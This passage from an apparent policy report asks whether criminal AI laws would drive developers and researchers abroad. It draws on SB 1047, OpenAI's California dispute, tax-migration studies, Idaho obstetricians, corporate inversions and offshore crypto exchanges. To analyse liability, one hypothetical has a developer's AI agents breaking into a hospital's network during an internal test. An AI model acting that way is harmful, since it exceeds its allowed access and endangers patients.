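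Critics had a better case against an earlier version of the bill. One startup founder objected that, before training a model, developers would have to state under penalty of perjury whether it would have hazardous capabilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In the July text, both certificates came after the model's release. Some critics worried more about investigation than conviction. Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause against developers, and an executive could find an investigation frightening even if he expected to be cleared.

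Y Combinator's claim about companies outside California was wrong, since the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. The argument was also an odd one to make to startups, because the bill applied only to very expensive models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had noted in June. Wiener added that people always predict an exodus when California regulates, and that San Francisco had recovered after some in the industry declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology. His point is fair but limited, since an industry can grow overall while some companies leave because of a law.

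On 15 August Wiener removed the perjury penalty. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. On 21 August OpenAI still predicted in its letter to Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The letter didn't mention perjury or prison, and its main argument was that the federal government should regulate frontier models, so the prediction evidently did not depend on criminal liability.

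OpenAI also endorsed a warning by Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped a company that still did business in the state. Withholding a model from Californians might have worked, but the company would have lost customers in a very large market. OpenAI did not say it would do either.

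Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53. Amendments had reduced SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic supported SB 53, though it had opposed SB 1047 before that bill was amended in August 2024.

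### OpenAI's talk of leaving California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option (SFist, 2025). OpenAI had begun as a non-profit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a company in which investors could hold ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan, and either could have sued or set conditions. If the plan failed, investors might have withdrawn about $19 billion in funding, according to The Decoder. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

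Leaving California would probably have gained OpenAI little. It was already incorporated in Delaware, so it could only have moved its headquarters and staff. California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI would have had to stop doing business there and move its assets out to escape his authority. The location of its researchers would also have made a move difficult, according to Stocktwits' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan*.

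Altman later withdrew the threat. In a call with the attorney general, Rob Bonta, he said that OpenAI would not leave or sue even if Bonta blocked the restructuring, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites the Journal. On 27 October the two sides signed an agreement (California Attorney General, 2025) in which OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring.

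OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is weaker than it sounds, because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the non-profit board's ability to pursue its mission. Another clause requires only 21 days' notice before the company moves its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI could still leave if its directors decided they had to. But it signed four weeks after Newsom approved SB 53, so the law had evidently not made California intolerable to the company.

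The dispute carried no threat of prison, and the discussion was apparently about leaving the state. NZ Herald, reprinting a New York Times article, likewise reported that SB 1047's harshest critics feared AI development would move to other states. Moving from San Francisco to Texas is much easier than moving abroad, since nobody needs a visa and the company keeps its American chips and investors. The company also stays under the same federal criminal law. If OpenAI would not make the easier move with $19 billion at stake, a similar threat to leave the country deserves some scepticism.

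### Why the table is not a success rate

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Journalists report threats by companies that readers have heard of, which tend to be large and have many staff and customers to lose. Reports can also make a threat sound firmer than it was. Fortune (2024) said OpenAI claimed that companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed, but OpenAI had endorsed Lofgren's warning of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models.

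A search for companies that threatened to leave and then left would miss those that left quietly. A founder who incorporates in Singapore after reading a draft law has no reason to announce it. The search would also miss products that companies withheld or delayed without making a threat. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States and Britain in July 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until December.

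The most serious problem with counting how often companies followed through is that when a government gives in to a threat, no one can tell whether the company would have left. Google said it would withdraw search from Australia, and the government softened its bill. Google also threatened to remove news in Canada, where Meta did remove it, but kept it after the government agreed to limit what Google would pay. HSBC got a lower levy. SB 1047's opponents got the perjury penalty removed and then the whole bill vetoed.

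Suppose 30 companies threaten to leave and ten of them mean it. If governments can tell which ten are serious, they will make concessions to those and ignore the rest. Nobody will leave, and an observer will conclude that all 30 were bluffing. Governments can't identify serious threats that reliably, but even a modest tendency to concede to them would make threats in general seem less serious than they are.

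The count also depends on when it is made. Altman withdrew his threat within two days, while Tesla took well over a year to move, so a count at the end of 2020 would have treated Tesla's threat as a bluff. UBS may still relocate.

### Which threats deserve belief

A threat to leave is most believable when leaving would end the company's legal duty and cost it little. Meta's withdrawal of news from Canada met both conditions. Facebook's warning to the EU met only the first, and OpenAI's talk of leaving California probably met neither. Legislators can check both conditions by asking which duties would continue after the move and how much revenue, staff and equipment the company would leave behind, so they don't need to guess whether an executive is sincere.

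This means that if an AI offence is based on harm, a threat to withdraw deserves the most attention, particularly in a small country, and a threat to move the headquarters is much less believable. A threat to move would make more sense under a ban on development. But no company in the table moved its headquarters to another country, and none of the rules in the table banned developing a technology outright.

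Criminal penalties played only a small part in these cases. Legislators removed SB 1047's perjury clause before anyone had to sign a certificate. HSBC's directors accepted exposure to an offence that prosecutors were unlikely to charge. Musk reopened his factory in defiance of the county's order and asked the authorities to arrest only him if they arrested anyone. They arrested nobody, and he moved the company's headquarters long after the risk of arrest had passed.

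Anthropic came closer to testing this in 2026, when the president threatened it with criminal consequences and it was invited to expand in London. It stayed and went to court. But its executives may have thought the threat was empty, and its legal position was strong enough to win an injunction. Another developer facing a clear criminal statute might respond differently.

The Los Angeles Times gave the Sanders-Casar bill long odds of passing, so a developer can oppose it without threatening to leave, and the lack of a threat would be poor evidence that the developer would stay. Threats would become more informative if the bill gained enough votes to pass and its sponsors refused to weaken the prison terms. Companies would then have to decide whether to sign leases abroad, move executives' families and ask staff to follow, all of which are harder to reverse than a remark at a conference.

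## Whether skilled people move when the burden falls on them personally

A researcher who fears prison can emigrate even if the company stays. The best evidence on how readily skilled people move to escape a personal burden comes from taxes, because governments change them often and patent records show where inventors live. The closest comparison for the threat of prison is American obstetricians, who since 2022 have faced prosecution in some states for performing abortions.

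### Star inventors and scientists

Economists use an elasticity to measure how strongly people respond to a tax. Here, it is the percentage change in the number of people living in a place, or moving there, when the share of income they keep changes by 1%.

*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) used American and European patent records to track inventors' moves between countries from 1977 onwards. It focused on "superstars", the 1% of inventors with the most numerous and valuable patents, and estimated what each could have earned in every country where they might have lived. Because a recession might have been the real reason superstars left after a tax rise, the study compared them with less successful inventors, who often earn too little to pay the top rate. A recession should drive out both groups, but a higher top rate should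 mainly drive out the superstars.

The elasticity was around 1 for foreign superstars and 0.03 for those living in their home country, so superstars at home hardly responded to tax. The figure for foreigners includes people who chose not to come as well as people who left.

Inventors at multinational companies were also more likely to move abroad for lower taxes, probably because they could transfer between offices without changing jobs. Inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their company did more of its research there. A researcher at a frontier developer with one main laboratory may therefore be reluctant to move, but the new London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI would make a transfer easier.

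*The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) used patents filed between 1976 and 2010 to see whether star scientists' moves between US states changed when the gap between the states' taxes changed. In 2010, a high earner paid a marginal state income tax rate of 10.48% in Oregon and nothing in Texas. The long-run elasticity of these moves was 1.8, although the effect was small in the short run. If states had changed their taxes while local technology companies were already growing or shrinking, that could have explained the moves, but Moretti and Wilson found no sign of this in the years before the tax changes.

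Moving from Oregon to Texas is easier than emigrating, because a scientist needs no visa and his children can go to school in the same language. But the figure of 1.8 describes changes in how many people move each year, while the figure of 1 describes changes in how many live in a country, so comparing them doesn't show that Americans are nearly twice as mobile as foreign inventors. Suppose 20 of a state's 1,000 star scientists normally leave each year for a particular neighbouring state. If the share of income they could keep by staying fell by 10% relative to the neighbour, an elasticity of 1.8 would mean about 3.6 extra departures a year, or roughly 0.4% of the state's star scientists. Over a decade, the state would lose about 36 extra scientists.

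*Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviews this research and warns against treating the elasticity, or how strongly migration responds to taxes, as a fixed number. It varies with the people studied, the size of the place that taxes them and how far governments coordinate their taxes. *Do European top earners react to labour taxation through migration* adds that estimates for a few specific occupations may not hold for high earners in general. That is less of a problem here, because top AI researchers are probably more like star inventors than like the average lawyer or executive. Country size matters more, because a small country that taxed its researchers or threatened them with prosecution would probably lose a larger share of them than the United States would.

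### After Britain ended non-domicile status

Until April 2025, UK residents whose permanent home was abroad could claim non-domiciled ("non-dom") status and choose to pay no British tax on foreign income unless they brought it into the country. New arrivals now pay no tax on foreign income for four years, then pay the same taxes as other residents. The government also extended inheritance tax to long-term residents' overseas assets. Many newspapers and advisers predicted an exodus.

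No official count yet shows how many people left after the change. Young (2026), in *Non-dom tax take rose 9% to £13.6bn as numbers fell, HMRC says*, reported that accurate estimates would not be available until 2027. In July 2026, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, released figures for the year to 5 April 2025, the day before the new rules began. About 9,000 people left the non-dom population that year and 8,600 joined it, compared with 11,200 and 10,000 the year before. The government had announced the reform in March 2024, so these figures should have captured any rush to leave early. They show no such rush, but HMRC may revise them. Ministers originally said that 9,500 non-doms had left in 2023–24, according to Parallel Parliament's *Taxation*, and HMRC later raised that number to 11,200.

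Someone can also leave the non-dom population without leaving the country. Under the old rules, a non-dom who had lived in the UK for 15 of the previous 20 years became "deemed domiciled". According to an adviser quoted in Investment International's *Tax generated by non doms rises as exits continue*, some of the 9,000 may have done only that. The number of non-doms also fell sharply in the year to April 2018, but HMRC's *Statistical commentary on non-domiciled taxpayers in the UK* (2024) attributes most of the fall to people moving into the deemed-domiciled category. The headline of Carey (2026), *More than 1,000 non-doms left UK before tax reform took effect*, appears to rest on a related mistake, because 1,200 was the net fall in the two categories combined, not the number of people who had left.

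Private estimates vary widely. City AM's *Non-dom exodus could blow ‘black hole’ in public finances* reports the consultancy Chamberlain Walker's claim that at least 25,000 non-doms or former non-doms left in 2024, or at least 10% of the total. That implies a population of up to 250,000, about three times the 81,900 in HMRC's two categories. Not Ltd's *Blow to Chancellor’s tax take as 1,800 non-doms quit the UK* reports a later estimate by the same consultancy that 1,800 non-doms had left since April 2025, 50% more than the official forecast. The two estimates can't cover the same group. Tax Policy Associates (2024), a British think tank, had warned before the reform that opponents of a change in the law have an obvious incentive to exaggerate its effects.

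The most useful early evidence comes from payroll records. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they showed departures broadly in line with the official forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Preliminary UK Tax Data Eases Worries of Non-Dom Exodus, FT Says* (2025). The forecast was that a quarter of non-doms with trusts, who stood to lose most, would leave. If it was right, a large enough burden does drive out many of the foreigners it falls on. But City AM's *Just how many non-doms are leaving the UK?* criticised the report for relying on unnamed sources, and payroll records miss people who don't work in Britain, who may include some of the richest. *Reforming the taxation of non doms* (2024), by the IFS, a British research institute, predicted that recent arrivals would respond more than longer-term residents, which fits the difference between foreign and home-grown inventors.

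A rise in people telling HMRC they are leaving the country is weaker evidence. Taxpayers filed about 69,000 departure forms last year, up 32%, according to London Loves Business' *Taxpayer's flee as almost 69,000 tell HMRC they are leaving*. But the forms cover all kinds of taxpayers and don't record why they left. Many people file one only to claim a refund. In Royle's (2026) *It’s not just billionaires fleeing Britain*, a career coach says many of those leaving just wanted sunshine and better healthcare.

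The 2027 figures may not settle the question either. Advisers told Spear's (*Is Britain's wealth exodus about to accelerate?*) that some clients had to restructure a business or wait for their children to finish important school years before leaving. Researchers trying to escape a criminal law might take just as long, so few departures in the first year would be only mildly reassuring.

### Obstetricians under abortion bans

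In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and several states banned it. East Idaho News' *Idaho is losing OB-GYNs* reports that a provider who breaks Idaho's ban faces up to five years in prison and the loss of their medical licence. Doctors and medical organisations have objected that the state's laws criminalise a procedure that can be medically necessary (Sun 2025, *Idaho lost over a third of OB-GYNs since enacting abortion laws*).

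An Idaho obstetrician could not avoid the offence as easily as an honest executive could under Sarbanes-Oxley, because even a careful doctor might have to decide in an emergency whether the law allowed her to end a pregnancy. Leaving also protected doctors better than it would protect most executives, because a doctor who moved to a state where abortion was legal no longer risked prosecution under Idaho's ban for her new work. She could also leave without persuading a hospital to move with her.

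Idaho had 268 doctors practising obstetrics in August 2022. By December 2024, 114 of them had left the state or given up obstetrics and 20 new ones had arrived, a net loss of 94, or 35%. One doctor told East Idaho News that being assured she would never really go to jail felt "like the Legislature was giving us a pinky swear". British bankers seem to have grown comfortable with an offence that nobody used, but some Idaho doctors weren't willing to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

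However, a national study in the same medical journal found no significant change in where obstetricians and gynaecologists practised, AJMC (2025) reported. Trends were similar in states with total bans, partial bans and protected access to abortion. The two findings are compatible for three reasons.

- **What they counted.** The Idaho study counted doctors who had stopped practising obstetrics, including some who had closed their practices or retired, according to Palermo, in *New study shows ‘rapidly declining maternal health workforce’ in Idaho*. The national study looked at where doctors practised. A doctor who stopped delivering babies but still saw gynaecology patients in Boise would be a loss in the first study and no change in the second.
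- **What they compared.** Some of the 114 would have retired or moved without the ban. The national study could allow for this by comparing states with and without bans, but the Idaho figures only compare one state with its own past.
- **How large the area was.** If the states with total bans had 10,000 of these doctors between them, Idaho's loss of 94 would be less than 1% of the total. A severe local loss can easily disappear in an average that size.

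The national study is better evidence on whether criminal liability usually makes professionals move, because it has a comparison group. Idaho may still show what can happen in a small state whose doctors have attractive places to go nearby, since it borders Washington and Oregon, where abortion is legal.

The Idaho figures also combine departures with a shortage of arrivals. An earlier report found only two arrivals between August 2022 and November 2023, while the number practising fell to about 210, according to Boise State Public Radio's *New report shows 'dramatic exodus' of Idaho OBGYNs* (2024). If the two counts are comparable, about 60 doctors left or stopped practising in the first 15 months and 54 in the next 13, or roughly four a month in both periods, so there was no sudden rush. Arrivals rose from two to 18, though the later study may simply have found more of them.

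How much of the loss came from departures depends on how many doctors would normally have come and gone. Suppose the workforce would have held steady without the ban, with arrivals matching departures:

| Assumed normal turnover | Normal departures over 28 months | Extra departures | Missing arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 25 | 89 | 5 |
| 10% a year | 63 | 51 | 43 |

In both rows, the last two columns add up to the net loss of 94. With low turnover, nearly all of the loss comes from doctors who left or stopped because of the ban. With high turnover, almost half comes from doctors who never arrived. A country with a new AI offence could also lose researchers in both ways, and interviews with those who leave would reveal only part of the loss.

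The threat of prison was probably not the only reason doctors left. Some objected to a law that prevented them from giving the care they thought right, and might have moved even if the only penalty had been a fine. Sun reported that Dr Kylie Cooper, who moved to Minnesota, had no plans to leave before the ban. The law clearly mattered to her, but her move doesn't show which part of it made her leave. It would be just as hard to tell why AI researchers left after a ban on superintelligence, since some would go because they wanted to build it.

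### Stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The decision worried scientists because it restricted a whole field of research, much as a ban on advanced AI would. But it limited only federal funding, so scientists who stayed in the United States could still lawfully work on new cell lines with private or state money, without risking prison.

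A stem-cell scientist who left for Britain after 2001 was therefore probably looking for funding or a more welcoming government. Even a large exodus would have been evidence of how scientists respond to losing resources, not to criminal exposure. It would be most relevant to a ban's effect of stopping researchers from doing the work they care about, and a fine or a licensing rule could stop them equally well.

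### From a tax to a prison sentence

An elasticity can be turned into a rough number of researchers:

change in number = elasticity × percentage change in income kept × number of researchers

Suppose a country has 1,000 top AI researchers, of whom 600 are foreigners and 400 are citizens. It raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, and the researchers pay that rate on nearly all their income. The share they keep falls from 60% to 54%, which is a fall of 10%. With the elasticities that Akcigit and colleagues estimated, the country would lose:

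- 1 × 10% × 600 = 60 foreign researchers
- 0.03 × 10% × 400 = 1.2 citizens

The total is about 61, but it would be three if all 1,000 were citizens. In this example, the number of foreign researchers therefore matters far more than the exact size of the tax rise.

Suppose each researcher faced a 0.1% chance every year of a ten-year sentence. On average, that is 0.01 years in prison for every year of work, or just under four days. If researchers treated this like losing 1% of their income, the country would lose six foreigners and almost no citizens. If their dread of prison gave the risk a weight w of 10, they would treat it like losing 10% of their income, and the country would lose 60 foreigners. Tax studies can't be used to estimate w, because people don't dread a tax bill the way they dread prison.

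The comparison with taxes also fails because people can often avoid criminal punishment without moving. A resident can't avoid income tax by being careful, so he pays it every year or leaves, but a researcher can often avoid prison by following safety rules, refusing a dangerous project or changing jobs. Even the Sanders-Casar bill's prison terms may not apply to most of a laboratory's staff. For an offence like Slabe's, which only companies can commit, a tax-based estimate of how many people would leave is therefore probably too high.

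Researchers, like bankers, might react little until the first prosecution. An elasticity based on gradual responses to taxes would then overstate the number who leave in the early years and could greatly understate it after a conviction.

For a ban, the formula probably errs the other way and predicts too few departures, because even a researcher who obeyed the ban would lose the forbidden work. If his next-best job at home paid 30% less, the formula would predict that 180 of the 600 foreigners and about four of the 400 citizens would leave, before counting any fear of prison. The figure for citizens is hard to believe. It would be right only if someone who barely reacts to a small tax rise would react just as little to losing his chosen career, and the inventors in these studies could keep doing the same work whatever tax they paid.

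## Moving the legal seat without moving the business

A company can change its legal seat while its staff keep working in the same offices. American companies have done this for decades to pay less tax, and some have recently moved theirs from one US state to another, partly to protect their directors from lawsuits. An AI developer might hope to escape criminal liability in the same way.

### How a tax inversion works

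In a tax inversion, an American company puts a foreign company above itself and becomes foreign for tax purposes. The usual steps are:

1. The American company agrees to merge with a smaller company in a country with lower taxes.
2. The shareholders of both companies exchange their shares for shares in a foreign parent. The American company is larger, so its old shareholders own most of the parent and keep control.
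3. The American company becomes the parent's subsidiary. Its staff, factories and customers can stay where they are.
4. The parent lends the subsidiary money. The subsidiary deducts the interest from its American profits, and the parent receives it where taxes are lower. The parent can also charge the subsidiary for licences to use patents or software.

Suppose the parent lends the subsidiary $1 billion at 5% interest. The interest reduces the subsidiary's taxable profits by $50 million a year, which would have saved it $17.5 million in tax at the 35% American rate that applied until 2017. If the parent paid 12.5% tax on the interest, or $6.25 million, the group would have been $11.25 million better off each year. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021) describes licence payments as probably less important than these internal loans.

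One example is Eaton, an American manufacturer that announced a merger with the Irish-registered company Cooper in 2012. Eaton's shareholders expected to own 73% of the new Irish parent, and Eaton's chief executive was to run it. Eaton expected the merger to save $165 million in tax in 2016. Cooper had itself moved its legal seat out of the United States in an earlier inversion but effectively kept its headquarters there. Burger King merged with the Canadian chain Tim Hortons in 2014, and the combined company put its headquarters in Canada, but Burger King's American restaurants could not be moved.

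The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) counted 60 inversions between 1983 and 2015, drawing partly on a 2002 study by the economists Mihir Desai and James Hines. Almost 40% were in pharmaceuticals, insurance, or oil and gas drilling. According to the office, these industries may have had more to gain because the United States taxed much of their foreign income immediately. Among companies that were profitable before and after inverting, average tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18% within about a year, although some companies' rates rose. Many inverted companies kept their American headquarters. McDermott, an engineering company that carried out the first known inversion in 1983, moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but stayed in Houston.

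A change of legal seat may still lead to a real move later. Marples and Gravelle report that companies that inverted around 2000 did not systematically shift jobs or investment abroad, at least in the near term. According to the Tax Policy Center's *What are inversions and how did TCJA affect them*, Nirupama Rao later found that inverted companies increased their foreign share of staff and investment over time, compared with companies that had not inverted. But Rao's *Corporate Inversions and Economic Performance* (2015) describes the analysis as observational. Companies already planning to expand abroad may have been more likely to invert.

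### How Congress and the Treasury responded

In 2004 Congress added section 7874, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, to the tax code. The tax treatment depends on how much of the foreign parent the American company's former shareholders own. If they own at least 80%, the United States taxes the parent as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the American company cannot use losses to avoid tax on gains from transferring or licensing assets to related foreign companies.

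An American company worth $8 billion would face these results, if all the shareholders were paid in shares:

| Value of the foreign company | Old shareholders' stake | Treatment of the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 89% | American |
| $4 billion | 67% | Foreign, with the extra tax on transfers |
| $6 billion | 57% | Foreign, outside section 7874 |

A frontier developer would struggle to pass these tests. If it were worth $1 trillion, it would need a foreign partner worth more than $250 billion to get below 80%, and one worth more than $667 billion to get below 60%. Between the two thresholds, it would also owe tax for moving its models and could not use past losses to reduce it. If the models had risen in value by $100 billion, the tax could reach $21 billion at the current 21% rate.

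Section 7874 has an exception for a company that does substantial business in its new country. In 2012 the Treasury raised the share of the group's staff, tangible assets and income required in that country from 10% to 25%. A developer could not meet that test by opening a large London office while its data centres stayed in the United States.

Companies kept looking for ways around the ownership tests. A foreign company could issue shares to buy several American companies in quick succession, and each purchase made it big enough for a larger merger. In April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would ignore shares the foreign company had issued for American acquisitions in the previous three years. If half of the $6 billion company in the table came from such acquisitions, the old shareholders' stake would count as 73% instead of 57%. The Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2016) also proposed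 treating some internal loans as shares, so that companies could not deduct the interest. Rules announced in 2014 and 2015 had already made inversions harder and less profitable.

Within two days, the new rules ended the largest planned inversion. The American drug company Pfizer had agreed to merge with Allergan, an Irish-registered company that had grown through several American mergers. Pfizer's global headquarters would have stayed in the United States while its top executives moved to Ireland, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Merger of Pfizer and Allergan collapses*. When the companies called off the merger, Pfizer agreed to pay Allergan $150 million for its expenses. Allergan's chief executive complained that the Treasury had designed the rule to stop this deal and had changed the rules "after the game has started to be played", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New tax-inversion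 rules kill proposed Allergan-Pfizer merger* (2016).

In September 2017 a federal court ruled against the three-year rule in a case partly about whether the Treasury had followed rulemaking procedure, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce v. IRS*. The ruling did not revive the merger. The government dropped its appeal in July 2018, after readopting the rules with changes, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA, et al v. IRS, et al*.

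The Tax Policy Center knew of no major tax-motivated inversion between the 2017 tax reform and January 2024. The reform cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added penalties for inverting, so companies had less reason to leave and found it harder to do so. Earlier rules had reduced inversions without ending them. Four of ten inversions announced in 2014 before the Treasury acted went ahead, and companies proposed at least 14 more by January 2017.

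This history shows that a legislature can ignore a change of legal seat and tax a company according to who owns it and where it operates. But blocking that route may encourage a company to leave more fully. Three of the six companies that abandoned their 2014 inversions were instead bought by foreign companies. The Congressional Budget Office considers a foreign takeover more likely than an inversion to move economic activity out of the United States, because Americans lose control of the company.

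Evidence from other countries suggests that a company would not choose a destination only for its weak laws. *What Drives Corporate Inversions?* examined 691 inversions from 11 countries between 1996 and 2013. Companies tended to choose countries with lower taxes but similar standards of corporate governance, and shareholders disliked moves to weakly governed countries. If an AI developer moved its legal seat to escape prosecutors, its share price might fall, although investors might object less if the destination had strong courts but no AI offence.

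### Moves between American states

A company can move its legal seat to another American state without a foreign merger, usually after a shareholder vote. More than half of American public companies have their legal seat in Delaware, according to the law firm Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*. Taft says that several rulings, including those on Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, led more companies to consider states where directors were less likely to face personal liability. Nevada offers the broadest legal protection, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026).

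Between January 2024 and July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware, mostly for Nevada or Texas, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. The companies that proposed moving were mainly technology companies, some of them in AI, with a controlling shareholder or a founder in charge, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Moves to Texas appear to be increasing. Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* reported that 17 companies had sought to make that move in the 2026 season of annual shareholder meetings, and 11 had so far won approval. But a Delaware lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America* saw no "widespread exodus", only a few departures by founder-led companies.

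These moves support part of the argument that personal liability makes companies leave. The exit condition suggests why. C is small because nobody has to change offices. Moving also reduces the risk, because the law of the legal seat normally governs what directors owe shareholders. Founders can often win the necessary vote too. But companies also cited the general legal environment, and Texas and Nevada offer savings, so we cannot attribute all 33 departures to fear of liability.

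Some directors may have become less worried once states changed their laws. Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* reports that Delaware responded to the threat of departures by amending its law in March 2025, giving directors clearer protection in deals where they had a conflict of interest. Companies proposing moves later that year mentioned directors' and officers' liability less often, according to *The State of US Reincorporations* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Shareholders have also become more sceptical, with average support for moving falling from 93.5% in early 2025 to 82% in early 2026 (Giblin, 2026, *Trading Delaware*).

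The liability in these disputes is civil and mostly concerns directors' duties to shareholders. An AI executive who feared prison would gain much less from reincorporating in Nevada. Nevada can make it harder for shareholders to sue him, but it cannot protect him from a federal prosecutor or excuse a crime he commits in California.

### What a foreign parent would change in a criminal case

Under American tax law, a company's residence depends on its legal seat, wherever its managers live. Criminal liability usually depends on where someone committed the forbidden act, where it caused harm, or who the offender is. A company that moves its legal seat can therefore change its tax bill while its criminal exposure stays almost the same.

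Suppose an AI developer in San Francisco sets up an Irish parent company to own its American company. The parent also owns the trained models and licenses them to the American subsidiary, which employs the researchers and runs the data centres. The chief executive stays in San Francisco, while some directors live in Dublin, where the board meets. During an internal test in California, the developer's AI agents break into an American hospital's network.

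Suppose too that Congress has created a corporate offence of harm like Slabe's and a ban on developing superintelligence that carries prison terms. The main charges would be:

| Defendant | Offence of harm | Ban on development |
|---|---|---|
| American subsidiary | Possible, unless it took reasonable precautions | Possible, because it trained the model |
| Irish parent | Possible if it also developed and deployed the system, or the American staff acted for it | Possible if it ordered, funded or possessed the forbidden system |
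| Chief executive in San Francisco | None under Slabe's offence, which covers only companies | Possible if he directed the work with the required state of mind |
| Director in Dublin | None under Slabe's offence | Possible if she took part, though arresting her would be harder |

Having an Irish parent does not protect the subsidiary, because it developed and used the system in the United States and its staff and computers are still there. If it violated the ban, a court could fine it, seize its American assets and perhaps dissolve it.

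Prosecuting the parent would be harder. American law generally treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, so owning the subsidiary would not by itself make the parent guilty. Prosecutors could look for instructions from the Irish board, or show that the Californian researchers were also working on the parent's behalf. A parent that owned the models and approved each training run would have difficulty presenting itself as a passive investor. If the parent were convicted, an American court could fine it but not dissolve it.

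The chief executive would be in much the same position as before. Police could arrest him at home, and being employed by an Irish company would not be a defense. A prosecutor could also charge him under existing law if he lied to investigators or destroyed evidence. To reduce his exposure, he would have to move abroad himself or hand over the decisions that made him liable.

### What the structure could still achieve

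Having an Irish parent could make a case harder to prove. American investigators can demand records from the subsidiary and question its staff, but they might need help from Irish authorities to obtain board papers held only in Dublin. The computer logs from the hospital attack would still be in California. The board papers would matter more in a case against an executive, because they might show that he had read a warning and ignored it.

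The company could also make its important decisions abroad. If the Dublin board approved a dangerous test without telling the Californian managers about an earlier failure, those managers might lack the knowledge needed for a conviction. The directors would still be at risk, but American police could not simply arrest them in Ireland. This arrangement works only if the board really makes the decisions. If it always approved the chief executive's recommendations, his emails could show that he had made them.

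Having several companies and boards can also make it unclear who made a decision, even when all the evidence is available. Each executive might plausibly say he expected someone in another country to check the risk. Binance, a crypto exchange, went further and claimed to have no headquarters. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by copying the British rules for senior bankers and requiring every developer to name a responsible executive who lives in the country.

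Finally, the structure could protect valuable assets such as models if the Irish parent owned them, because a fine or forfeiture order against the American subsidiary alone might not reach them. The group would still lose the staff and data centres it needed to use the models, unless it had replacements elsewhere. A criminal law could also follow section 7874 and treat a foreign parent as part of the American company when the same people own and run both.

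But lawmakers have less freedom to fix mistakes in a criminal law than in a tax law. The 2004 inversion law applied retroactively to deals completed in 2003, and the 2016 rules stopped a merger that had already been agreed. The US Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct a crime, so a developer could keep any advantage it gained from a loophole before Congress closed it. After that, the developer would have to stop using the loophole or risk prosecution for continuing.

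For an established company, these advantages might not be worth the expense. If a foreign parent reduced the chance of a corporate conviction from 10% to 8%, and a conviction would cost $2 billion, the expected saving would be $40 million. Pfizer agreed to pay nearly four times that amount for Allergan's expenses on their abandoned merger. An executive might still favour a foreign parent if the shareholders paid for it and it made his own conviction less likely.

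A startup could get the same structure for far less by creating its parent abroad before it had valuable models to transfer. Section 7874 would not apply, because there would be no existing American company to acquire. The founder would still face prosecution for crimes committed in California if he built his laboratory there. To reduce that exposure substantially, he would have to move the work itself elsewhere. That is a bigger step, similar to the one Manus, an AI company founded in China, took when it moved to Singapore.

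## Offshore crypto exchanges and the US prosecutions of their founders

A crypto exchange is a website where customers trade digital currencies or bet on their prices. It needs little more than software, staff and bank accounts, so its founders can run it from almost anywhere. In early 2023 American crypto entrepreneurs warned that tough enforcement would push them offshore. Schwartz (2023), in *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario*, called this warning "tired rhetoric" that bankers had used for years. But some of the world's largest exchanges were already offshore and avoiding American rules.

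Few of these companies had left the United States. BitMEX's founders registered its parent company in the Seychelles, Binance began in Shanghai, and FTX moved to the Bahamas from Hong Kong. Terraform Labs, which issued its own digital coins, was a Singapore company. Their history therefore provides little evidence about whether established American companies leave, but it is the best available evidence on whether founders who work offshore escape prosecution.

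### Why American customers were enough

BitMEX let customers bet on the price of bitcoin with up to 100 times their own money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2020), it never had a physical presence in the Seychelles. That made no difference to the charges, which prosecutors built in three steps:

1. A company that takes futures orders from American customers, and accepts money to back them, must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.
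2. A company that has to register must also run a programme against money laundering, which includes checking who its customers are.
3. An executive who wilfully causes the company to ignore this duty commits a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

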